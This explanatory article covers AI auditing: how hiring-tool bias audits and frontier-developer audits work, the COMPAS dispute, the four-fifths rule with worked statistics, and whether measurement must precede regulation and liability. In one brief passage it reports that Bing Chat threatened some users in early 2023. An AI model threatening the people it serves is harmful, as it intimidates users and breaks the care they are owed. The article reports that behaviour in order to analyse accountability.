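# AI auditing as a precondition for regulation and legal accountability

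## What is an AI audit?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of an organisation that builds or uses one, against stated criteria. An auditor gathers evidence, judges it against those criteria and reports a conclusion to someone who can act on it. The practice borrows from accounting and the social sciences. Because it is still new, people who call for audits often mean different things by the term.

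Much of the interest in AI audits comes from a problem of enforcement. A legislature can forbid discriminatory hiring software, and a court can order a company to pay for harm that its AI model caused, but officials and judges first need to find out what the software did and what the company knew. Many lawyers, researchers and legislators conclude that audits must exist before anyone can regulate AI or hold a company liable for its harms. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) defines an actor as accountable to a forum, such as a regulator or the voters, if the forum can request information about the actor's conduct, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. An audit can provide the information, but the actor is not accountable under this definition unless someone can also impose a sanction.

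An AI audit might examine a hiring tool or a frontier developer. A hiring tool is software that scores or ranks job applicants, and the usual concern is that it favours one sex or race. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies that use such tools to obtain an independent bias audit and make the results public. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* describes this as the first legally required algorithmic bias audit. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and the concerns include cyberattacks, theft of the model and unintended behaviour. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at more than twenty organisations, includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Several US state laws instead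 set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic and independent process" for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the criteria are met. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry uses the same wording. An audit also involves the auditee, which is the company or public body being examined, and the people who receive the conclusion, making five parts in total.

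| Part | Hiring tool | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee | The employer that uses the tool | The company that trains the model |
| Criteria | The city's bias-audit law; discrimination law | The developer's own safety rules; statutes; industry best practice |
| Evidence | Records of who applied and who got through, by sex and race | Test results, training records, board minutes, interviews |
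| Conclusion | How far selection rates differ between groups | Whether the developer keeps to the rules, and how sure the auditor is |
| Audience | Applicants, the city, the public | The board, sometimes a regulator; a shorter version for the public |

Criteria deserve the most attention, because an honest auditor can reach a favourable conclusion by applying weak ones. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lets auditors take criteria from published standards, the law or the organisation's own policies. These policies matter a great deal in audits of frontier AI developers, which publish frontier AI frameworks, their rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. But developers write these rules themselves, so the criteria may be weak. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying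 this system". Confirming that claim would establish little, so they want auditors to hold developers to outside standards as well.

The ISO definition of audit evidence, which the railway agency lists under *Audit evidence*, covers records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. If a vendor says its hiring tool is fair, an auditor needs something to check that claim against, such as a log of applicants and outcomes. For audits of a frontier developer, Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of source, from the model's internal parameters to approval emails and casual conversations with staff. How much of this an auditor sees usually depends on a private contract with the developer.

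Auditors call the degree of confidence in a conclusion "assurance." Accountants distinguish "limited" assurance from the higher "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for frontier AI. Near the bottom, the auditor relies on what the company says, and at the top, the auditor can rule out serious deception. They do not think the upper two levels are feasible yet. Some writers also use "assurance" for the whole activity. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it instead of "audit" because "audit" sounds punitive and suggests a single visit after something has gone wrong.

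### Where the practice came from

The everyday meaning of "audit" comes from accounting. In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors, who had no good way to monitor the managers spending their money. A financial auditor works with the company's cooperation, sees its books and tries to cover the accounts as a whole. The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), called auditing a "ritual of verification" that he thought mainly provided comfort.

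Social scientists use "audit" differently, to mean an experiment that tests for discrimination. In an audit study, two testers who differ in only one respect, such as race, approach the same landlord or employer, and researchers compare how each is treated over many such visits. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers often used written applications instead of testers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés under different names and reported in 2004 that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. Researchers don't ask the landlords or employers for permission, because warning them would spoil the experiment.

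*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this method to software. Its opening example was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents, which listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was why it had built the system. US regulators responded in 1984 by ordering disclosure of the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. Discrimination is not spelled out in any line of code, and what an algorithm does depends on the data that people feed into it, so a researcher may read all of the code and still be unable to predict its behaviour.

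Besides code review, they described four ways to study a platform from outside: surveying its users, sending it automated queries, creating fake accounts (the "sock puppet" audit), and recruiting real people as testers. They favoured real people, largely because automated probing risked breaking US computer-misuse law. They also noted that the housing studies of the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas a study of a search engine targets one company with the legal resources to respond. Much of the later work has dealt with online platforms, and Urman and colleagues (2024) list personalisation and price discrimination among the common subjects.

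The best-known investigation of this kind examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of the tool's use in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists used records instead of testers. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth (a check of 400 cases suggested that just under 4% of the matches were wrong). They then looked at who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. Among those who had not, the tool had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) as medium or high risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%).

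Critics replied that the statistics were faulty and did not show bias in the tool. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the black defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk went on to reoffend, against 59% of the white defendants with that rating, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. COMPAS therefore looks largely fair to anyone who thinks a score should carry equal meaning across groups, but very unfair to anyone who thinks people who would not reoffend should face equal odds of a bad score. Both sides could accept the same counts and still disagree, and ProPublica had no law or standard that settled which criterion applied.

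The two traditions still give the word "audit" different meanings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), written with the charity DataKind UK, distinguishes a "bias audit", which tests one hypothesis using a system's inputs and outputs, from a "regulatory inspection", which checks a whole system against rules. A bias audit that finds no difference between men and women leaves race, age and everything else about the system untested, but a reader who has financial audits in mind may conclude that the whole system passed.

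### Models, systems in use and organisations

An auditor also has to decide what to examine. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, distinguish audits of a model before its release, audits of the applications that people build on it, and "governance audits" of the company that develops the model. They argue that auditors need to do all three and coordinate them, using the output of one as an input to the others.

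Suppose a vendor builds the hiring tool on a general-purpose language model. An auditor could test the model alone by giving it matched résumés and comparing the scores. But the employer decides which jobs the tool covers and what score earns an interview, and recruiters decide how far to trust the ranking. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, a system can look fair in the laboratory and still discriminate in a particular workplace, so the auditor of a system in use needs records from that workplace. An auditor of the organisation would also ask, for instance, whether anyone at the employer watches the results and has the authority to switch the tool off.

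For a frontier developer the organisation matters even more, because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it, if a thief steals it or staff use it in risky ways internally. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole from one component. They also say that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying frontier model has also been audited. That looks too strong for the hiring tool. An auditor can count who got an interview without knowing anything about the underlying model, though the count is weak evidence of what will happen after the developer's next update.

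### Evaluations, red teams, impact assessments and inspections

Several related activities are often called audits. The most important one to distinguish from an audit is an evaluation, a test that measures what a model or system can do or tends to do. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The women's impact ratio, meaning their selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This ratio is an evaluation result. It becomes an audit finding once an auditor compares it with a criterion such as the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Similarly, a frontier model's high score on a test of hacking skill is not a violation by itself. An auditor would check whether the developer had promised extra safeguards for a model with that score, and whether those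 safeguards exist.

In red-teaming, an authorized group attacks a system as an adversary would, to find its vulnerabilities. A successful attack is good evidence of a vulnerability, but a failed one is harder to interpret because it may reflect the team's limited skill or time. Like an evaluation, a red-team exercise can provide evidence for an audit, but the red team need not decide whether the company met its obligations.

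An impact assessment is more open-ended and examines how a system might affect people. The Ada Lovelace Institute traces the idea to environmental impact assessments. A system's creators or buyers usually carry one out before deployment, as under the Canadian government's scheme, though researchers sometimes study the effects afterwards. An employer might use one to decide whether to buy a hiring tool.

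An audit is harder to distinguish from a government inspection. The difference is legal power, since a regulator with statutory authority can compel a company to hand over data that an ordinary auditor would have to request. The methods overlap, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) treats a technical audit as one component of a regulator's inspection.

### Internal and external audits

ISO classifies audits by who conducts them. In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or other interested party examines the organisation, as when an employer audits the vendor of its hiring tool. Third-party audits include certification audits and audits required by statute. Even an outside consultant is doing an internal audit under the ISO definition if they audit a company on that company's behalf.

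*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) compares internal and external auditing. Internal auditors can examine source code and training data while developers can still change them, but their results seldom leave the company, and the public has little reason to trust those results. External auditors are more credible, but if they start only after deployment, harm may spread while the company works on a fix. Their credibility depends on real independence, which is hard to secure when the company being audited pays them.

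Laws and companies do not always follow these categories. In a legal text, "audit" may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of how auditors treat AI systems with many components, adds that practices called audits often lack independent oversight. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that its product "passed an audit" unless the company also says who did the audit and what criteria they used.

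### Regulation and liability

The law can use an audit in two ways. One is regulation, in which a legislature or agency sets a rule in advance and a regulator enforces it with fines or orders, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An employer that uses a hiring tool in New York without the required bias audit breaks the rule even if the tool treats everyone alike. According to Brundage and colleagues, governments rarely conduct audits themselves and concentrate on setting standards and punishing violations. In that arrangement, the auditor's job is to show the regulator who complies.

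Liability starts from an injury. A person who has suffered harm sues, and a court decides whether the defendant must pay. The most general claim of this kind is negligence, and the claimant has to establish four elements:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of caution that the law expects.
- Causation: the breach brought about the harm, and the connection is close enough for the law to count it.
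- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. The injury would be easy to show, but the patient would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers its users might hurt, that its safeguards were inadequate, and that better ones would have prevented the attack. An audit helps most with the second point, which lawyers call breach. Standards of care for frontier AI are unsettled, as Brundage and colleagues note, so a court may decide years later that a choice the company made under uncertainty was negligent. An audit report from before the accident records what the company knew and did at the time. It can clear a careful developer or show that a careless one ignored a warning.

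Rejected job applicants sue under discrimination statutes more often than for negligence, because negligence law mostly protects people against injury and property damage. Some American discrimination claims are based on unequal outcomes and do not require proof that the employer meant to discriminate. For these claims, the selection rates in a bias audit may be the most useful evidence an applicant can get.

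## Why would measurement have to come before regulation?

Four arguments support the view that measurement has to come before regulation. They concern what governments know, which rules they can enforce, where they can draw a legal line, and what a court can trace to a cause.

Measurement covers more than audits. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and call it monitoring when a government does it repeatedly. Testing a hiring tool, counting AI incidents and estimating the computing power behind a new model are all forms of measurement.

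### What developers know and governments do not

Governments manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic data. Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that governments had nothing comparable for AI and mostly relied on calling in experts, which was slow and haphazard. They predicted that if this continued, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments had no tools to deal with, and officials would respond to each surprise with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Industry would also pay for its own measurement schemes, built around commercial interests.

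Several governments have since founded institutes that evaluate AI models, but developers still disclose little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures. The average disclosure score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for a model's effects after release. Companies also choose which failures to explain. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). A developer could even train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out.

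This is good evidence that governments know too little, but not that they must learn more before making any rules, since the obvious way to get information from a reluctant company is to require it. Whittlestone and Clark wanted to avoid such a requirement by having governments look only at what an ordinary customer could see. That can be enough for products on sale. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial computer vision systems from outside and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. But the same approach would miss unreleased models.

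### Rules that nobody can check

Suppose a city forbids employers from using hiring tools that select women at less than 80% of the rate for men. If employers keep no record of applicants' sex, neither the city nor the employers can tell who is breaking the law.

An employer that cares only about money will comply if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $100,000 and the city catches one violator in fifty, the fine has to exceed $5 million. Heavy fines can partly make up for weak detection, but no fine will deter an employer that has no chance of getting caught.

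AI systems are harder to police than most products because developers keep changing them. In an example from Whittlestone and Clark, a company may add new photographs to a facial recognition system after a regulator has tested it, so the regulator has to keep checking it.

All of this concerns enforcement, and a legislature can act well before enforcement begins. The city could pass its law in January, make employers keep records from March and impose the first fine two years later. Some breaches can also be found without testing. A regulator can see that a developer has missed a reporting deadline, and employees sometimes disclose things no outsider would find. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for those who do.

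### Drawing a line through something contested

If a law sets a numerical limit, the number has to measure what the legislature cares about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the social sciences' distinction between constructs and their measurements to explain how a number can fail to do this. Fairness, risk and teaching ability are "constructs", which nobody can observe directly, so researchers measure something observable and infer the construct from it. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it captures the construct.

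Random error makes a measure unreliable, whereas systematic error makes it invalid. If someone measures a friend's height many times with a ruler, the small random errors cancel out in the average. Averaging the heights listed on thousands of dating profiles does not remove the systematic error, because both sexes exaggerate, men more often and by more.

Invalid measures can do damage. Some American health-care providers used software to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and the software used each patient's predicted costs as a proxy for need. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were black. A regulator who checked only how accurately the software predicted costs could easily have approved it.

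Fairness is harder still, because people disagree about what it is. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute, for example, wanted different things from a risk score: equal error rates or equal meaning across groups. An imperfect tool cannot equalise all its error rates and also give scores the same meaning if the groups reoffend at different rates. An invented example shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
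|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 40 |
| Of these, people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, and the tool gives one to 60% of reoffenders in each. Yet people who will not reoffend are much more likely to get a high rating if they are in group A. More careful measurement would only confirm this conflict. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that such disputes are about values, and that expressing them mathematically hides the choice from the people it affects most. A legislature that wants "fair" scores therefore has to write its definition of fairness into law before an auditor can test the scores against it.

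Rules for frontier developers have a similar problem. Engineers can estimate fairly consistently whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, so the threshold in several state laws is reasonably reliable. Its validity as a sign of danger is more doubtful, and may be declining because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, developers now need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Testing models for dangerous behaviour seems more relevant, but the tests have validity problems too. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI have paid limited attention to whether their tests measure what they claim to.

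The case for measuring before regulating is strongest when a rule depends on a number, because people adjust their behavior to the number. For example, American schools that judged teachers by their pupils' test scores encouraged teaching to the test. But validity is a matter of degree, as Jacobs and Wallach stress, so a legislature that waits for a fully valid measure will never regulate.

### Tracing a harm to its cause

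Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurance agency that sets premiums with an AI system. Customers complain about high rates. An auditor submits test applications and confirms that people in certain parts of town pay more, though there could still be an innocent explanation. The auditor then gets access to the agency's systems and finds that the model relies on old data from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more accidents. A customer who sued could now explain what had gone wrong and what the agency should have done about it.

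Farley and Lansang want governments to make such audits compulsory. Their example is hypothetical, though, and courts can get evidence without them. Once an American lawsuit is under way, the claimant can usually demand the defendant's internal documents. Bommasani and colleagues describe how litigation forced tobacco companies to reveal what they knew about smoking, decades after they had learned it. A court can therefore start from an injury and gather the evidence afterwards, even if the process is slow.

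If a developer has replaced the model and deleted the logs, a claimant may never be able to show what the system did. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. This is a good reason for legislators to require record-keeping early, but not a reason to postpone liability.

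### Rules that need little measurement

Some laws avoid much of the difficulty. A city could ban the automated ranking of job applicants. Inspectors would have to find out whether an employer used such a tool, but nobody would need to calculate an impact ratio. However, the ban would also remove any tools that treat applicants better than human recruiters do. Farley and Lansang say that AI has made hiring fairer in certain cases. The city cannot know how common those cases are without measuring, so even a well-enforced ban could be a mistake.

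Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer. If a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model, uncertainty about how dangerous the model is counts against the developer, and the legislature can pass the law without resolving it. But the regulator will have to judge the first application when it arrives, and without valid tests it would have little to go on except the developer's word.

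Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. In the case of the hospital patient injured after criminals used a frontier model to attack the hospital's computers, the court would no longer have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. That may be the hardest part of the case to measure. The patient would still have to show that the criminals used the model and that their attack led to the injury.

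Legislators can also rely on theory. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Theory is a weaker guide for AI policy, because physicists understand nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands what the next frontier model will do. Still, a legislature can have good reasons to act before it has any record of injuries.

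### Laws that create the evidence

Auditors have often needed legal backing to measure anything. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such research. Farley and Lansang blame the weakness of voluntary audits on legal barriers and the lack of mandates and accepted standards.

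The threat of lawsuits can even make companies measure less. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw may help plaintiffs. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal decision, as a case in which a company's internal communications about risk counted against it. A company that faces liability but has no duty to keep records has a good reason not to look for dangers in its products. A documentation duty takes away that option, which suggests that legislators should introduce it together with liability.

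Some legislatures have already put regulation first. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes how the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 turned algorithm auditing, until then largely a research project, into a regulatory requirement. The EU law also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms.

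California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is the leading American example for frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says the law is meant to generate evidence for later policies. The law lets companies design their own risk management, since they hold most of the expertise, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and allows government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that California has also passed SB 813 to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

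If regulation comes first, a law may create demand for audits faster than anyone can learn to do them well, and a poor method written into law early may be hard to remove. Terzis and colleagues fear that traditional audit firms will standardise the work and displace more ambitious research methods. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

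### How pesticide rules and tests developed together

Pesticide regulation shows how a government can combine rules with measurement. According to Bommasani and colleagues, American regulators judge pesticides through toxicity studies that consider human exposure and long-term ecological effects. They re-evaluate products as the science changes and can grant conditional registrations or emergency exemptions when farmers need a product. California also fines people who break the rules on pesticide use.

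The rules and the studies support each other. A manufacturer that needs approval has a reason to pay for toxicity studies, the studies help regulators decide how farmers may use the product, and later findings can reopen the decision. Regulators did not have to wait for toxicologists to finish their work, which is still going on.

A pesticide is a fixed chemical that laboratories have established methods for testing, but a developer can change an AI model after approval. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described techniques for evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc". They add that a state can control pesticides within its borders much more easily than computing. The comparison is a good argument for developing rules and tests at the same time, but a weaker one for letting AI regulators approve or refuse each model today, since they would have to use much worse tests.

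### "Measure first" as a reason for delay

Casper and colleagues object that demands for evidence have long been used to delay regulation. Their main example is tobacco, for which Bommasani and colleagues give the dates. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Meanwhile tobacco companies, whose own research had confirmed the harm, paid for campaigns that emphasised doubt. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

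The tobacco industry abused the demand for evidence, but that does not establish that AI companies are doing so, and Bommasani and colleagues explicitly decline to assume that the two industries have the same motives. Tobacco companies were also disputing strong findings about deaths that had already happened, while the evidence for catastrophic risks from AI was still partial in 2025.

Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because it produces information. They list 15 process measures, including registration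 of frontier models, incident reporting and independent risk assessments. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, none fully required independent risk assessments.

California is a recent test case. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but also for safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors. He then convened the expert group that produced the California report in June 2025, and SB 53 became law that September. The one-year delay was short compared with the delay in regulating tobacco, and the state ended up with much of the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*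 (Winshell, 2025) states in its headline that the law "trades away safety and liability provisions", and attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The expert group had taken no position on particular bills, so lobbying seems a better explanation than the group's findings.

Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring registration practically negligible, which is plausible if a few large companies only have to fill in a form. Investigations are more expensive. Stan reports that one inquiry by the AI evaluator METR, into a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Process rules can also delay regulation, just as calls for more research can, if a legislature spends ten years collecting reports and never acts on them.

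### Logical and practical preconditions

Rules can exist without measurement, as bans and reporting duties show, so measurement is not a logical precondition of regulation. Applying a rule does require finding out something about the conduct it covers. For a reporting duty, though, that may be whether a document arrived on time, which the regulator needs to know only after the law has passed.

The claim that measurement must come before regulation is stronger as a practical claim about whether rules work. It holds for rules that depend on how an AI system behaves, such as a limit on bias, a requirement for adequate safeguards or a licence only for safe models. Officials who cannot measure these things validly will have to guess or take the company's word. Even for these rules, legislators often have to act first to get the evidence, by requiring records and giving auditors access. They can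 set limits on behaviour once auditors have learned to measure it, and revise those limits as the measures improve.

An auditor can calculate the hiring tool's selection rates once employers keep the right records, so a city that has defined fairness can set a limit now. Nobody has a comparably accepted measure of the chance that a frontier model will contribute to a catastrophe. Legislators can already require disclosure and audits, but they also have to decide whether to restrict the models themselves. *Trust but Verify* calls this an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late may leave society exposed to serious harm. More measurement would reduce the uncertainty, but legislators would still have to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime.

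## How is an audit of an AI system carried out?

An auditor sets the scope, chooses criteria, turns each criterion into a test, gathers data, runs the tests, judges the results and reports them. Auditors often have to go back a step, for instance when they find that the records they planned to use don't exist.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes an early audit process for companies that audit their own products before launch. Most of the team worked at Google, and they borrowed heavily from older industries. They adopted failure modes and effects analysis from aerospace, where engineers list the ways a design could fail and rank them for testing. They also adopted the medical device industry's design history file, a running record of how a product was developed.

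"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" describes an audit with five stages. In scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could hurt. In mapping, they find out who built each part and interview those people. In the third stage they collect documents, such as a datasheet on the training data, and in the fourth they test the product against the company's own AI principles. In the last stage, reflection, auditors and engineers decide what to fix.

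Raji and colleagues tried this on two invented products. The first was a photo booth camera that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At the mapping stage, the auditors saw that this seemingly harmless product could exclude autistic customers and people from cultures with different smiling habits. Better training data and an off switch would fix most of that. The second product screened children for risk of abuse. The audit might end that project, because a missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family.

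Victor Ojewale and colleagues later reviewed 435 audit tools and described seven stages of an audit, which Kun summarises. These stages start with finding out that an AI system is in use and end with campaigning for change, so they suit outsiders better. Published methods still outnumber completed audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* covers 58 documents on auditing AI systems with interacting parts, and nearly two-thirds of them propose an approach without applying an existing one.

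### Fixing the scope

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for one kind of job over six months, 600 from men and 400 from women, and a hiring tool decides who advances to an interview. The auditor first writes down which version of the tool, jobs, dates and groups of applicants the audit covers, and what it excludes. When Christo Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring platform Pymetrics in 2021, they examined one product and excluded the company's other tools, which they could not access.

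The hiring tool itself may have several parts. One program extracts facts from résumés, a ranking model scores them, and a recruiter reads the ranking. The ranking model may in turn depend on another company's language model. Each connection can fail while every part works as designed:

- The résumé reader may misread a foreign date format and turn ten years of experience into none. The auditor can compare what it extracted with the original documents.
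- The recruiter may interview only the top twenty names, whatever their scores. The auditor can compare the rankings with the interview list.
- The language model's developer may release an update that reorders the applicants. The auditor can keep a fixed set of résumés and rerun it after every update.

Audits often miss faults that involve more than one part of an AI system. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, many documents treat a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. Only about 10% of them assess whether the connections between parts work, and 7% assess who has the authority to overrule the system. Providers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them rarely worked together on a complete trace, so a fault that starts with one and shows up at the other is especially easy to overlook.

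### From a criterion to a test

Auditors cannot test a criterion such as "the tool must not discriminate against women" until someone decides what to count. American auditors usually start with the four-fifths rule. It comes from 1978 guidelines that were still among the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in the 2024 edition of the federal code. Federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group with the lower selection rate. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the federal law against employment discrimination may apply to AI tools that have such effects.

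The four-fifths rule is easy to calculate but rather crude. A gap of eight percentage points breaches it when the selection rates are 30% and 22%, but not when they are 90% and 82%, where the ratio is 0.91. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) traces many ambiguities to how the agencies defined the rule and how people use it. Auditors would therefore do well to add a statistical test, and to settle how they will apply the rule and the test before looking at the results.

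### Gathering the data

The auditor needs to know who applied, who advanced, and the sex and race of each applicant. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should keep these records, though those with many applicants may keep them for only an adequate sample. If an employer keeps no records and a group is under-represented in its workforce, enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

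Decisions about cleaning the data can matter as much as the choice of test. Suppose 40 of the 400 women withdrew before the tool scored them. If the auditor counts them as applicants, 88 of 400 women advanced, or 22%. If the auditor excludes them, 88 of 360 advanced, or 24.4%, and the impact ratio for women rises from 0.73 to 0.81. This moves the employer above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so the auditor should explain the decision in the report. The calculations below assume that nobody withdrew.

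### Running the test

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 |
| Advanced | 180 | 88 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22% |

The women's impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73, which is below 0.8. Selecting eight more women would have raised it to exactly 0.8.

Could this be luck? Across both sexes, 268 of the 1,000 applicants advanced, or 26.8%. If the tool in fact treated men and women alike, their rates would still differ a little from one batch of applicants to the next. The standard error gives the typical size of that chance difference:

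√(0.268 × 0.732 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 0.0286

That is about 2.86 percentage points. Dividing the actual gap of 8 points by this figure gives a z-score of about 2.8. If sex made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about five times in a thousand. Most researchers treat anything rarer than one in twenty as statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the test does not identify the right one.

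It also does not show how large the disadvantage is. To estimate that, the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true ratio in 95% of repeated samples. The true ratio is the one the tool would settle at after a very large number of similar applicants. Statisticians calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio because ratios are lopsided, with a lower limit of zero and no upper limit.

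1. The logarithm of 0.733 is −0.310.
2. Its standard error is √(0.70/180 + 0.78/88) = 0.113.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.531 and −0.089.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives about 0.59 and 0.92.

The whole interval is below 1, which fits the finding that women do worse. But it includes 0.8, so the data are not enough to tell whether the true ratio breaches the four-fifths rule. At the same selection rates, the employer would need about 6,500 applicants before the top of the interval fell below 0.8. For someone who only wants to know what happened to these 1,000 people, the ratio was 0.73 and this uncertainty doesn't matter.

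With a quarter as many applicants, 45 of 150 men and 22 of 100 women might advance. The rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z falls to 1.4 and the interval widens to between 0.47 and 1.14. The auditor could no longer rule out that the tool treats the sexes equally, or that it halves women's chances, so the result is too inconclusive to count as a pass.

Small samples cause false alarms too. Suppose a tool advances 27% of each sex, and 60% of applicants are men. With 1,000 applicants, women's rate would fall below 80% of men's by chance about 2% of the time. This rises to about 15% with 250 applicants and about 25% with 100. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) also urged caution about the rule in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*.

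The EEOC guidelines make some allowance for this. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and the agencies may then consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere. A ratio above 0.8 can still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The practical test matters for very large employers, where even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants, in the same mix of men and women, selection rates of 30% and 29% give a z-score of 3.4 but an impact ratio of 0.97.

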